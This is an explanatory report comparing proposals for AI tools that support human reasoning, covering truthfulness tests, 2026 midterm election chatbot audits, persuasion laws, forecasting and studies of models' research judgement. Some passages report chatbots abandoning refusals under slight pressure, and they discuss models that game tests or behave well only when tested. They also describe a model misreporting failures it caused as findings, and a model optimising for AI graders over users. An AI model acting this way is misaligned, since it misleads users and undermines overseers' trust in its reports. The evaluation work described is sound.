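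These measures won't earn trust if they address the wrong doubts. Finnveden suggests describing possible futures to officials, AI researchers, Democrats and Republicans, and asking which systems they would trust and why. He warns that people are bad at predicting their reactions to vague hypotheticals. The surveys might also show that people already trust AI too much, in which case the useful project would be to give them reasons for doubt.

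### A public agency and limits on persuasion

Finnveden would also like governments to have a source of AI advice that belongs to neither a company nor the party in power. His precedent is the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s so that Congress would depend less on budget figures from the president's staff. A similar agency could use the best AI to advise on policy. Alternatively, the government could require every AI system it uses to be neutral and honest, and have a non-partisan body verify this.

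He thinks politicians are more likely to agree to such an agency before they know what it will conclude. The comparison with the budget office is only partly encouraging. People can eventually check a budget forecast against what happened, but much policy advice also depends on values, and later events can't show whether an AI weighed those fairly.

Finnveden's other policy proposals would limit persuasion, and later experiments have strengthened the case for them. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of how they felt about the candidates. Far fewer than 3.9 per cent may have changed their vote.

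In the January 2024 list, Finnveden says he is not sure what a good law would look like. One idea is to require live AI conversations paid for by a political campaign to include sources for every claim or keep consistent positions with every user. He thinks it would plausibly be a good thing if this made the campaign's chatbot less engaging. Another idea is to stop organisations from paying a company to change what its chatbot says about them. People should also know when they are talking to a machine, which California already requires in some cases. Researchers could first test whether a proposed rule makes an AI worse at spreading falsehoods without making it much less useful for honest purposes.

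A consistency rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector could pose as two different voters and compare the answers. But the rule would not stop a campaign from telling drivers only about its new roads and cyclists only about its new cycle lanes.

### Chatbots and the 2026 midterm elections

The US elections of November 2026 led several organisations to run large outside checks. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI services on 63 close races. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which Gardner founded, commissioned the study. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer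 in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, which supports Forethought's case for a public ranking.

NPR reported these results and ran a smaller test of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, Anthropic objected that part of the nonprofit's study used an interface for programmers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar answers.

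Other tests produced very different error rates. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a study that found a factual error in nearly 36 per cent of election answers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) gives error rates of up to 48 per cent for basic information in 3,000 AI-written voter guides. But Lee reports that in an audit by the nonprofit States United, the rate of factual errors for ChatGPT and Google's AI had fallen to zero.

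Much of the variation must come from what the testers asked and what they counted as a failure. States United found that ChatGPT left out the list of candidates when answering 88.9 per cent of questions about who was running for governor. Those answers would pass a test that checked only for false statements. Refusals raise the same problem. In the study Gardner presents, 32 per cent of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. A certifying body would have to decide how to count missing information before its certificates meant much.

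Most of these tests also don't show whether people would have done better without AI. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) made that comparison for false stories spread by foreign states. Chatbots mostly pushed back against the stories and did better than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot with a noticeable error rate can still be better than what its users would otherwise read.

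NPR's own election test comes closest of these to testing sycophancy. Its reporter posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, an independent concerned about living costs and a conservative opposed to gun regulations. Bot Mutiny recounts that all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. Saying the voter was in a hurry overcame most of the refusals, and four chatbots then gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider. None gave the independent a list.

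This shows that the chatbots stopped refusing under light pressure, but not that they were flattering anyone, since matching candidates to a voter's priorities can be a useful service. Researchers could test for flattery by having the liberal and the conservative ask the same factual question, such as whether a gun law had reduced crime, and comparing the answers.

OpenAI replied that NPR's experiment set out to obtain a particular response and did not represent normal use. Anthropic said that requests for voting recommendations appeared in about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude during one week in September. A small share of conversations can still involve many voters. In the survey Lee cites, 40 per cent of people who used chatbots for election information, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote.

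The evidence on political bias is less clear. Kulp (2025) reported that MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day in 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers. The traits the models associated with each candidate changed over time, so a single test could soon be out of date. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, another group of researchers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. The nonprofit's study included questions based on attacks on Democratic candidates, but Gardner mentions no matching set for Republicans. Without one, the answers cannot show whether chatbots treat the parties differently.

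### Training for the test

Once companies care about a public test, they can train their models to pass it. A model might learn, for example, that a question comparing two AI companies is probably checking for bias. Forethought suggests changing the testing methods from time to time. Testers could also keep some questions secret. If a model got 2 per cent of the published questions wrong and 10 per cent of equally difficult secret ones, the gap would show how much it had learned about the test instead of the subject.

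Training for a test does little harm when the test covers what users need. A company that taught its chatbot every state's registration deadlines just to improve its score would still be helping voters. Training for the test is more harmful with qualities such as manipulation, which a test can capture only in part. Keeping the questions secret would not catch a system that recognised tests in general and behaved well only during them. Catching such a system requires evidence from real use, which adjudication is meant to provide. The later lists have no clear replacement for adjudication.

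### Who judges the judge

*Truthful AI* itself warns that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. Finnveden has the same worry about laws, and thinks a ban on blatant falsehoods by AI might be good if the threshold were high and the judges fair, but very bad if it became a tool for pushing a political agenda.

In 2026, according to The New Republic, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. Enforcing it would require the commissioners, whom the president nominates, to decide which answers are ideological. That could expose their decisions to political influence, even though hardly anyone wants a secretly ideological chatbot.

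Finnveden replies that institutions with different political affiliations could check the same AI system, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the results converged. A certificate from both a left-wing and a right-wing institute would be hard to dismiss, just as a Community Note is more persuasive when people who usually disagree endorse it. But each side might trust only its own institute. The reader who wrote to Forethought feared that half the public would see even a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing. The reader proposed a separate model with all its training data open to inspection, but this would reassure experts more than the many people who could never inspect the data.

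Governments could also limit themselves to rules that don't require officials to decide what is true. They could require companies to disclose who pays to influence their chatbots, or forbid a campaign's chatbot from telling different voters contradictory things. A captured regulator could still apply such rules unfairly, but it would have less power over what people may hear. However, a chatbot could tell everyone the same falsehood without breaking these rules. Private evaluators might expose the falsehood, but they could not force the company to correct it.

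## Which ideas recur, and how independent the agreement is

Truthfulness evaluation, which tests whether AI systems' statements are accurate and not misleading, appears in six of the seven main lists. Only forecasting appears in all seven. These counts are limited evidence of which projects are best, because several of the lists share authors and almost all the authors know each other.

### Sixteen ideas in seven lists

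In the table below, D means that a list develops the idea, with more than a line or two on how it would work or how someone could start on it. M means that the list only mentions the idea, by naming it or stating what it should achieve. A dash means the idea is absent. The fellowship column covers the call but not the companion site with suggested projects, so a dash there is weak evidence that the fellowship left the idea out.

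The last column counts groups of authors instead of lists. The groups are Finnveden, with two lists; Todd, with one; and people who work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, with four.

| Idea | *Project ideas* | Todd | *What's Important* | *AI Tools* | *Hackathon categories* | Fellowship | *Design sketches* | Lists | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting by AI or with its help | D | D | D | M | D | M | D | 7 | 3 |
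| AI analysts for policy and strategy | D | M | D | M | – | M | D | 6 | 3 |
| Coaches, critics and checkers for a person's own reasoning | D | M | – | M | D | M | D | 6 | 3 |
| Truthfulness evaluation | D | M | D | M | D | – | D | 6 | 3 |
| Past-casting | D | M | D | – | – | – | D | 4 | 3 |
| AI fact-checking of what people read | M | – | – | M | D | – | D | 4 | 2 |
| Rhetoric highlighting | M | – | M | – | M | – | D | 4 | 2 |
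| Scalable oversight and related methods | D | M | D | – | – | – | – | 3 | 2 |
| AI for philosophy | D | – | M | M | – | – | – | 3 | 2 |
| Automatic question writing | – | – | D | – | – | – | D | 2 | 2 |
| Experiments on which arguments mislead people | D | – | D | – | – | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| Laws to limit AI persuasion | D | – | D | – | – | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| Public agency for AI advice | D | – | M | – | – | – | – | 2 | 1 |
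| Crux finding | – | – | – | – | D | – | M | 2 | 1 |
| Reliability tracking | – | – | – | – | M | – | D | 2 | 1 |
| Provenance tracing | – | – | – | – | M | – | D | 2 | 1 |

The most popular ideas are also the broadest. Helping people reason can mean finding contradictions in someone's essays or warning them before they send an angry email, so nearly anyone writing about this subject would include some version of it. A specific design like provenance tracing is much less likely to appear. Part of the agreement at the top of the table is therefore about aims, and is little help in deciding what to build.

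If only developed proposals count, forecasting drops from seven lists to five and truthfulness evaluation from six to four. AI analysts, reasoning assistants and past-casting are on three each. Forecasting is the only idea that all three groups support by this count.

Some of the marks are debatable. Todd gets one for truthfulness evaluation because he suggests finding ways to tell when existing models are telling the truth, which is close to but not quite the same as a public test of truthfulness. Without his mark, five lists propose the idea. The mark for provenance tracing in *Hackathon categories* depends only on the phrase "deep source review" in a suggestion about checking the claims in an essay. A stricter reader would say that only the *Design sketches* propose it.

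### Who worked with whom

Finnveden opened his January 2024 list for Forethought by thanking Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI could change society, for many of the ideas in it. Todd credits Shulman with first suggesting AI for epistemics as a startup idea. In his August essay for Forethought, Finnveden again credits Shulman with many of the ideas and refers readers to an interview with Shulman about government and society after human-level AI. So the three lists from 2024 all draw on Shulman's thinking, though Todd and Finnveden may each have had their own reasons to find it convincing.

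Cotton-Barratt links the later lists. He co-wrote *AI Tools*, *Hackathon categories* and the *Design sketches*, and was a mentor on the fellowship run by the Future of Life Foundation, which also supported his work on *AI Tools*. Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote *Hackathon categories* with him, used to work at the foundation. Oly Sourbut, who worked on the fellowship, wrote two of the sketches with Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob, according to Forethought's list of his articles (*Oly Sourbut*).

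The groups are also linked in many ways. *AI Tools* refers readers to Finnveden's August essay for more on epistemic applications and thanks him for comments. Hackathon entrants got a link to the same essay, and Manifund lists Finnveden, Ozzie Gooen and Owain Evans among the attendees. The acknowledgements of the *Design sketches* name all three. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt also co-authored *Truthful AI* in 2021, so their later lists' agreement that somebody should test AI systems for truthfulness repeats a view they had already published together.

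A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. If *n* people each make an estimate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, then the average of their estimates is as reliable as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent estimates. Nobody has measured the correlation between these authors' judgements, but if it were 0.5, seven lists would be worth 1.75 independent ones. Four lists would already be worth 1.6, so the last three would add very little. However many more lists the same circle published, the total would never reach two.

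An idea that recurs in lists with shared authors can still be a good one. People who discuss a proposal for two years may find its faults and drop it, so its survival across several lists is some evidence that it is good. The groups also did not simply copy each other. If Todd and Finnveden count as one group because of Shulman, seven of the sixteen ideas have support from only one group. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues knew Finnveden's lists well but left out laws, a public agency, scalable oversight and the experiments on misleading arguments. Neither Finnveden nor Todd proposed crux finding, reliability tracking or provenance tracing. These differences make it a little more meaningful when both groups choose the same idea, as they did with automatic question writing.

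### The example of community notes for everything

Counting lists can overstate independent agreement, as it does for "Community notes for everything". *Hackathon categories* and the *Design sketches* both develop the idea under that name. *AI Tools* calls more generally for AI that does high-quality fact-checking, which makes three lists if that counts as a version of the same idea. Cotton-Barratt co-wrote all three, so they count as one group.

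Automatic question writing appears on only two lists, but they come from different groups. It ranks below community notes by number of lists but above them by number of groups.

Finnveden's one line in January 2024 about constant fact-checking could count as support from a second group, though his tool lacked the agreement rule that distinguishes Community Notes. That rule comes from X, where it was working long before any of these authors proposed extending it. The results from X are much better evidence for the idea than its appearance in a third list would be.

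### A list from another tradition

A better check is whether people with different concerns arrive at the same ideas. In May 2025, FIRE (2025), an American free-speech organisation, announced a $1 million grant programme for "truth-seeking" AI with the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that wants technologists to study philosophy. Their worry was censorship, not AI takeover or human extinction. They feared that hidden ranking rules would suppress dissent, that companies afraid of legal liability would restrict what people could say, and that flattering chatbots would dull people's judgement until they stopped asking why.

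FIRE gave three examples of projects it might fund. The first, an "AI challenger" that finds flaws in a user's assumptions and coaches them, is very close to the honest friend in *Hackathon categories*. The second, an arena where AI models debate while a crowd scores them, resembles the debate methods in scalable oversight, although a crowd may reward the more entertaining debater. The third, a tamper-proof public record of every answer an AI gives, has no close equivalent in the seven lists.

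In August, after 27 projects had won grants, Cosmos Institute's *Truth-seeking AI Accelerates* (2025) described what the funders wanted next. Their top request was for ways to check information in the style of Community Notes while keeping human judgement. They also wanted file formats that resist censorship and ways to identify AI output to establish where ideas come from. This last request has a different purpose from provenance tracing, despite the resemblance, because a reader who knows that a person wrote a sentence still doesn't know whether the evidence supports it.

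Neither document includes a request for forecasting, and nor does Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants*, which describes the programme as it stood after a round closed in July 2026. The outside list therefore omits forecasting, the only idea in all seven others, but includes community notes, which has a single group behind it. The most likely explanation is that each group chose tools for the danger it had in mind. Forecasts are an obvious response to the danger that leaders will misjudge an unprecedented technology. They offer much less to someone who fears that a few companies will decide which opinions people can see. This is no reason to think forecasting bots are a bad idea, but the case for them depends more on accepting the longtermists' picture of the future than the unanimous count suggests.

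In one case, people from two traditions pursued similar work for different reasons. A Cosmos Institute grantee trained a language model on American English from 1990 to 2019 to predict both a document's contents and the year it was written. The grantee wanted to study how language changes, such as the word "cell" moving from biology towards technology. A similar model might help to date web pages for past-casting, as Finnveden wanted, although a forecasting test would need pages dated by month as well as year.

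The programme has some connection to the people who wrote the lists. A notice called *Project Grants, AI and Truth-Seeking* advertised it on a jobs and funding board for effective altruists, many of whom are longtermists, so some applicants may have come from the same circle. The Cosmos Institute also suggested building on work to scale up human judgement with language models, a phrase that closely matches the title of the paper behind X's AI note writers. Because both groups admire the same working system, their agreement on community notes is weaker evidence than if each had come up with the idea independently.

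Coefficient Giving's call for proposals closely matches Finnveden's ideas, which is to be expected because Finnveden gave substantial input to it. The call asked for forecasting bots, automatic question writers, fact-checkers, argument analysers and "fact tracers" that follow a claim from source to source. It also asked for experiments on whether people are better informed after talking with an AI, which Finnveden had proposed in August 2024. The looser match with Cosmos and FIRE is more informative, because those organisations had less reason to agree.

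### From laws to products

Finnveden named two favourite projects at the start of his January 2024 list for Forethought. One was an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions, and the other was developing and advocating laws against bad persuasion. He labelled projects by the kind of work they needed, including governance, advocacy, surveys and writing as well as machine learning.

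Two years later, Forethought addressed its overview of the *Design sketches* to people who want to imagine the technology and to "builders and makers". The sketches contain advice on finding first customers with an urgent need, designing browser extensions and selling to finance companies. The proposals no longer include laws, a public agency or AI for philosophy. *AI Tools* still listed AI for philosophy in March 2025, as a way to avoid subtle but catastrophic moral errors.

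The change is smaller than a comparison of the first and last lists suggests, and it could largely be due to different people writing the lists rather than the field changing its mind. Finnveden's first list already included products, such as an AI adviser that would explain events to civil servants quickly enough for them to keep up as the world accelerated. Todd was writing for founders by May 2024. The *Design sketches* still contain research projects, including past-casting tests of forecasting and scenario planning. Every legal proposal in the table comes from Finnveden, who has not published another list of his own since August 2024.

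He wrote both the January and August lists, so the differences between them don't come from a change of author. The August list focuses more on technical work but keeps some suggestions for laws and a public agency. He did not consider non-technical work less important, which is some evidence against the view that the authors lost faith in policy.

The lists propose things to build rather than laws partly because of their intended readers. Participants in a one-day hackathon cannot enact a law, and the Future of Life Foundation described its fellowship as something between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. An author asked to write for these readers will suggest things they can build, regardless of the author's views on legislation.

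Building tools also became much cheaper, while passing laws became no easier. At the hackathon, Andreas Stuhlmüller said that models had just become good and cheap enough to analyse all news articles or check every sentence of a document. According to Manifund, he joked that a programmer could paste a project description into an AI coding tool, type "please continue" five times and have a working demonstration. In January 2024, several of the tools later included in the *Design sketches* would have been too expensive to run at scale.

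Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's strategic argument in *AI Tools* is the only one of the explanations that gives a reason to prefer products. A small team can usually speed up a helpful application without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require broad agreement. Many people can build tools in parallel, but those who work on policy often compete for influence over a few important decisions. AI may also improve faster than governments can respond. The argument works best for tools that people will adopt voluntarily. It works less well for restraining a campaign or company that profits from manipulation, because they wouldn't have to use the product.

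The availability of funding probably had a similar effect. A site belonging to the prediction market company Manifold hosts notes on conversations after the hackathon. According to these notes, funding was less of a problem than in other new fields. The participants thought they could get money but had no projects ready to spend it on, so they made finding founders a priority. Lists of buildable products are a natural way to attract founders.

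The Future of Life Foundation has since become a possible customer. In its *Lab leaks black holes and eggs epistemic case study*, a call for tools and methods to investigate disputed questions, the foundation says it hopes to use the results in its own strategy and that good work could move millions of dollars a year. It thanks Goldhaber, Stuhlmüller and Austin Chen of Manifund, who were all involved in the hackathon. This is an advantage over another list of ideas, because an organisation that will use a tool has a strong reason to notice whether it works. But if the same group of people proposes the tools, funds them and becomes their first user, its approval will not show whether anyone else wants them.

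### Ideas that appear only once

Several specific proposals appear in only one of the seven lists:

| List | Proposed only there |
|---|---|
| *Project ideas* | Surveys of what would make people trust AI; a book on when to trust it; AI-written exercises for practising good habits of thought |
| *AI Tools* | Collecting examples of identified errors to train AI that helps people avoid big mistakes |
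| *Hackathon categories* | Credit for people whose information improves an AI forecast; an argument parser; "microlies" |
| *Design sketches* | Automated scenario planning; public intelligence analysis; recommender systems that aim for what users will later endorse; personalised learning |

The ideas in the *Design sketches* have had the least chance to recur, because none of the other six documents came later. Coefficient Giving also asked for automated scenario planning before Forethought published its sketch, so that idea has a little more support than the table shows. Other proposals may be rare because they interested only one person. For example, Goldhaber signed the entry on crediting people for information, and nobody else took it up. Some proposals reappear as parts of larger tools, such as the rhetoric highlighter, which would do some of what an argument parser does.

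Finnveden's survey and book are absent from all six later lists, which is more telling because more lists could have included them. The book would have explained which methods of training and testing could justify trust in an AI system, what companies would have to do to show outsiders that they had used them, and how to answer objections such as that AI learns from biased people. It would have urged readers neither to trust surprising AI statements blindly nor to dismiss them. A book does not fit well in a hackathon or a fellowship for builders, and much of its technical content would soon be out of date.

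The omission of Finnveden's survey is harder to explain, because it would cost little and the later authors clearly want the information. In the sketches on forecasting and strategy, Forethought says that trust will ultimately be a central challenge. Elsewhere in the series, it proposes market research. For reliability tracking, the *Design sketches* suggest finding out what most people would need before they actively chose to use such a tool. Finnveden's survey might have found that people already trust AI too much. Market research is unlikely to reveal this, because it is designed to find ways to get more people to use the product.

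## Whether these tools need special effort or will come with better models

A tool that helps people reason today may be useless in a year, when a better AI model can do the same job unaided. The people who built it might then wish they had waited. Every list that discusses this risk treats it as serious, but their conclusions differ. Finnveden looks for work that will last, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think short-lived work can be worth doing if it comes at the right time.

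### How work becomes obsolete

In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects much of the work that quickly improves AI's reasoning to stop mattering within a couple of years. One reason is the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation tend to eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. In chess, for instance, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those that relied on human ideas about good play.

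The same could easily happen to a forecasting scaffold, which is software that leads a model through a series of steps, such as looking up how often similar events have happened, searching the news and averaging several estimates. Finnveden thinks future forecasting systems will still take such steps but will decide when to take them. Code that fixes the order would then be no help.

The other reason is that AI companies have strong commercial incentives to build agents that can work for longer and use ordinary software, and to learn how to train models on AI-written data. These advances would improve a forecasting bot, and a small group working on them would soon fall behind. Finnveden therefore prefers projects that turn computing power into training data, such as automatic question writing. He also likes benchmarks, because developers may keep trying to beat a good one for years.

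He would like some of this work to happen inside AI companies. Staff there could plan around unreleased models, and they would already be working on the problem if outside groups could no longer compete. In 2024 he worried that the models might not yet be good enough, or might need a lot of tedious work that would not carry over to later models. Todd points out that a group also has to weigh access to a company's models against its own independence.

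Todd advises founders to build something that improves as AI does. A bot that can send its questions to whichever model is best would get better with every release. A company that spent most of its money adapting one model would have to pay again to adapt the next one.

### What a few months' lead is worth

In *AI Tools*, written for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that the market will eventually produce most valuable applications, and they find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important one forward by decades. They think special effort might gain only weeks or months for products that obviously make money, but many months or even years for products that are less profitable or harder to imagine.

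Suppose AI that can run a separate persuasion campaign for every voter arrives in March 2028, and a fact-checker good enough to counter it arrives in June. Voters would be unprotected for three months. A project that brings the fact-checker forward by four months would have it ready in February. A new model released in June might do the same job with no special effort, but the project would have protected voters from March until then. If the project gained only two months, the fact-checker would arrive in April, leaving voters unprotected for a month.

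How much that last month matters depends on the danger. Propaganda does its harm gradually, so one unprotected month is better than three. If the danger were a single irreversible event, such as an AI system seizing power as soon as it could, a tool that arrived a month late might be as useless as one a year late.

These dates also favour the argument. If nobody knows which will come first, the fact-checker might be equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the danger to two years after it. Gaining four months changes the order only if the fact-checker would otherwise have arrived less than four months after the danger, which has a probability of 4 in 48, or about 8 per cent. That could still justify a small project if the danger is severe enough. But somebody has to choose the tool carefully, because most speed-ups will not change which comes first.

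Commercial incentives are one guide to which tools need special effort. FutureSearch, Preseen and Cassi AI already build forecasting systems, so a charity that funded another might speed up progress by only a few weeks. A public truthfulness benchmark has no obvious buyer, because companies that score badly won't want to pay for it and few users will look it up. Special effort would probably make more difference to the benchmark.

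The ordering argument can justify a scaffold that will soon be obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think such a scaffold is worth building if it helps during a critical period or helps produce data sooner for later systems to use. But they also say that when a job can wait until AI can do it easily, people could do something else in the meantime.

### When building becomes cheap

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that AI may soon do most of the work of building these tools. In its view, model quality was the main obstacle in about 2024, but by 2026 many useful tools could probably run on existing models, and the bigger obstacle was that nobody had put in the work to develop them. Once AI can do most research and programming, anyone willing to pay for enough computing power should be able to build a strong version quickly.

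Builders will not be able to tell whether a tool's answers are true through computing power alone. A programmer can run code to see if it works, and a forecaster can wait for the event, but there is no such check on whether an explanation of a difficult idea has made it clearer or only left the reader feeling satisfied. A system trained to give explanations that people like could become very good at satisfying readers without making the idea clearer.

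People can judge the answers, but this will take up a growing share of the human work as AI takes over programming. For example, a tool might need 1,000 hours of programming and 200 hours of expert judgement, so experts do 17 per cent of the work. If AI cuts the human programming to 10 hours, the experts' share rises to 95 per cent. AI could replace the experts too, but then somebody has to make sure that the first AI judge's small errors shrink rather than grow as later systems learn from it.

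Trust also remains a problem. A mediocre tool that arrives early could keep its users by recommending itself and talking down its rivals. Forethought's authors worry about this most with tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and subject knowledge, and they think responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Automation could remove that advantage, because computing power is available to anyone who can pay. They see this as a reason to start work on such tools early.

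### Three ideas and the next generation of models

The table applies each view to a forecasting scaffold, a truthfulness benchmark and a trusted track record. Some entries are inferences from what the authors wrote about similar projects.

| | Forecasting scaffold | Truthfulness benchmark | Trusted track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden | Likely to become obsolete, but could show people what is coming | Likely to last, and motivates further work | Worth starting early |
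| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt | Worth building if it helps in a critical period | Gives developers a target | Helps people adopt a tool as soon as it works |
| Todd | Good if it can use each new model | Fits his interest in telling when models are truthful | Build it on ordinary problems first |
| *AI for AI for Epistemics* | Soon cheap for anyone with enough computing power | A good job for groups with less money | Valuable, but the wrong tool could win people's trust |

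The scaffold loses the most value when a new model comes out. For example, if the model looks up past cases without a reminder, the code that reminded it is no longer needed. The parts most likely to stay useful are those the model cannot supply itself, such as access to a private database or a collection of resolved questions.

The benchmark lasts longer, but it becomes less useful as models make fewer errors. On a test of 1,000 questions, it is easy to tell a chatbot that makes 100 errors from one that makes 150. If their successors make 5 and 8 errors, the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work, has already had a similar problem. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. A truthfulness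 benchmark will therefore stay useful only if somebody keeps writing harder questions.

When a company changes the model inside its forecasting bot, 500 good forecasts by the old model are only limited evidence about the new one. The company's reputation for publishing its failures carries over more easily. To compare the models, the company could run both on the same live questions for a few months, or it could test the new one on events that happened after its training data ended. Extra computing power can't make building a track record much faster, because a one-year forecast takes a year to resolve. Of the three, a track record is therefore the strongest case for starting now.

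### Whether better models bring better judgement

Special effort would matter much less if judgement improved automatically along with models' other abilities. Tests from 2026 suggest that judgement improves quickly when somebody has already chosen the problem.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) gave 20 models eight research problems in AI. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, meaning it needed about 43 per cent as much computing power for its experiments as the best human expert to do equally well. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end favours the model. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

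Since December 2025 this measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results shows no similar acceleration. Still, nobody built these models specially for the test, so the efficiency gains support the case for waiting for better models.

The models do worse when they have to decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with pairs of research proposals written by Claude. Experienced AI safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs in which one proposal scored clearly higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the higher-scoring proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the other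 models performed close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may just have been luckier than the others. It also got 69 per cent right on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which suggests that the way the test presented the choice caused some of its errors. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The answers counted as right are only the researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

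Studies in other settings support the same conclusion, though. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The models' best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

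Epoch's tests of AI models on its own work are the closest to the analysis that the lists propose for AI. In October the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. They were better at well-defined tasks like coding than at tasks requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to write that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models' abilities. A similar mistake in advice to a government could do a lot of damage.

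*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November round in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new version closed about half of the remaining gap in a few weeks, while OpenAI's closed none. Better general scores therefore do not guarantee better judgement, but judgement can improve quickly without help from outside groups.

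The models in Hong's study also preferred their own output to better human work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. Both tendencies make it riskier to rely on AI judges when building epistemic tools.

One likely reason for the uneven progress is that models get better at whatever developers can score. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) notes that AI companies speed up their own research by giving AI systems tasks with measurable results, and urges safety researchers to write more such tests for their field. People would still have to decide which measures mattered. frmsaul's argument supports Finnveden's preference for benchmarks, since a good test of strategic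 judgement could direct the companies' much larger budgets towards improving it.

### How much a specialised system adds

Public forecasting contests give only indirect evidence on how much a scaffold adds to the model inside it, because the bots differ in both. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, the team of ten leading bots did far better than the team of all 274. Many of the bots probably used the same few models, so some of that difference must come from how people built them. Much of the rest could come from some bots using older and cheaper models.

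A scaffold's gain is easier to interpret when expressed as time:

lead in years = scaffold's improvement in Brier score ÷ yearly improvement of plain models

The Forecasting Research Institute estimated in 2025 that models' forecasting scores improve by 0.016 a year. At that rate, a scaffold that improved the score by 0.004 would match three months of waiting for better models. A four-month lead, as in the fact-checker example, would require an improvement of about 0.005. Both improvements are small enough to be plausible, but the lead is useful only if somebody needs better forecasts during those months.

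### The risk of speeding up AI in general

Some of this work might help create the dangers it is supposed to prevent. Sherburn treats skill at choosing experiments as a multiplier on computing power, which makes it an important influence on how fast AI improves. An AI that became better at choosing safety experiments would probably become better at choosing other experiments too.

If work on the fact-checker also brought the persuasion AI forward by two months, the danger would arrive in January 2028, and the fact-checker would again be too late because it wouldn't be ready until February. For the ordering argument to work, a project has to speed up the protection more than the danger, by a margin larger than the original gap.

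Todd acknowledges the problem and calls it controversial. He suggests choosing work that mainly improves safety, or being confident that the other benefits outweigh any contribution to general progress. He thinks it is less risky to find ways to tell when existing models are truthful than to develop new frontier models for forecasting. Finnveden's most ambitious past-casting experiments would need research on training models with mostly artificial text, but he declines to recommend that research because it would be too useful for building more powerful AI. He expects the companies to work it out themselves.

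Finnveden also thinks it may be possible to advance understanding separately from building. Policy analysis usually involves messy information from many fields and strong political biases, whereas engineers can more often split a problem into parts and model each precisely. Methods that correct for political bias should therefore help a policy analyst more than a chip designer. He suspects that favouring understanding is good overall, but says he is not sure.

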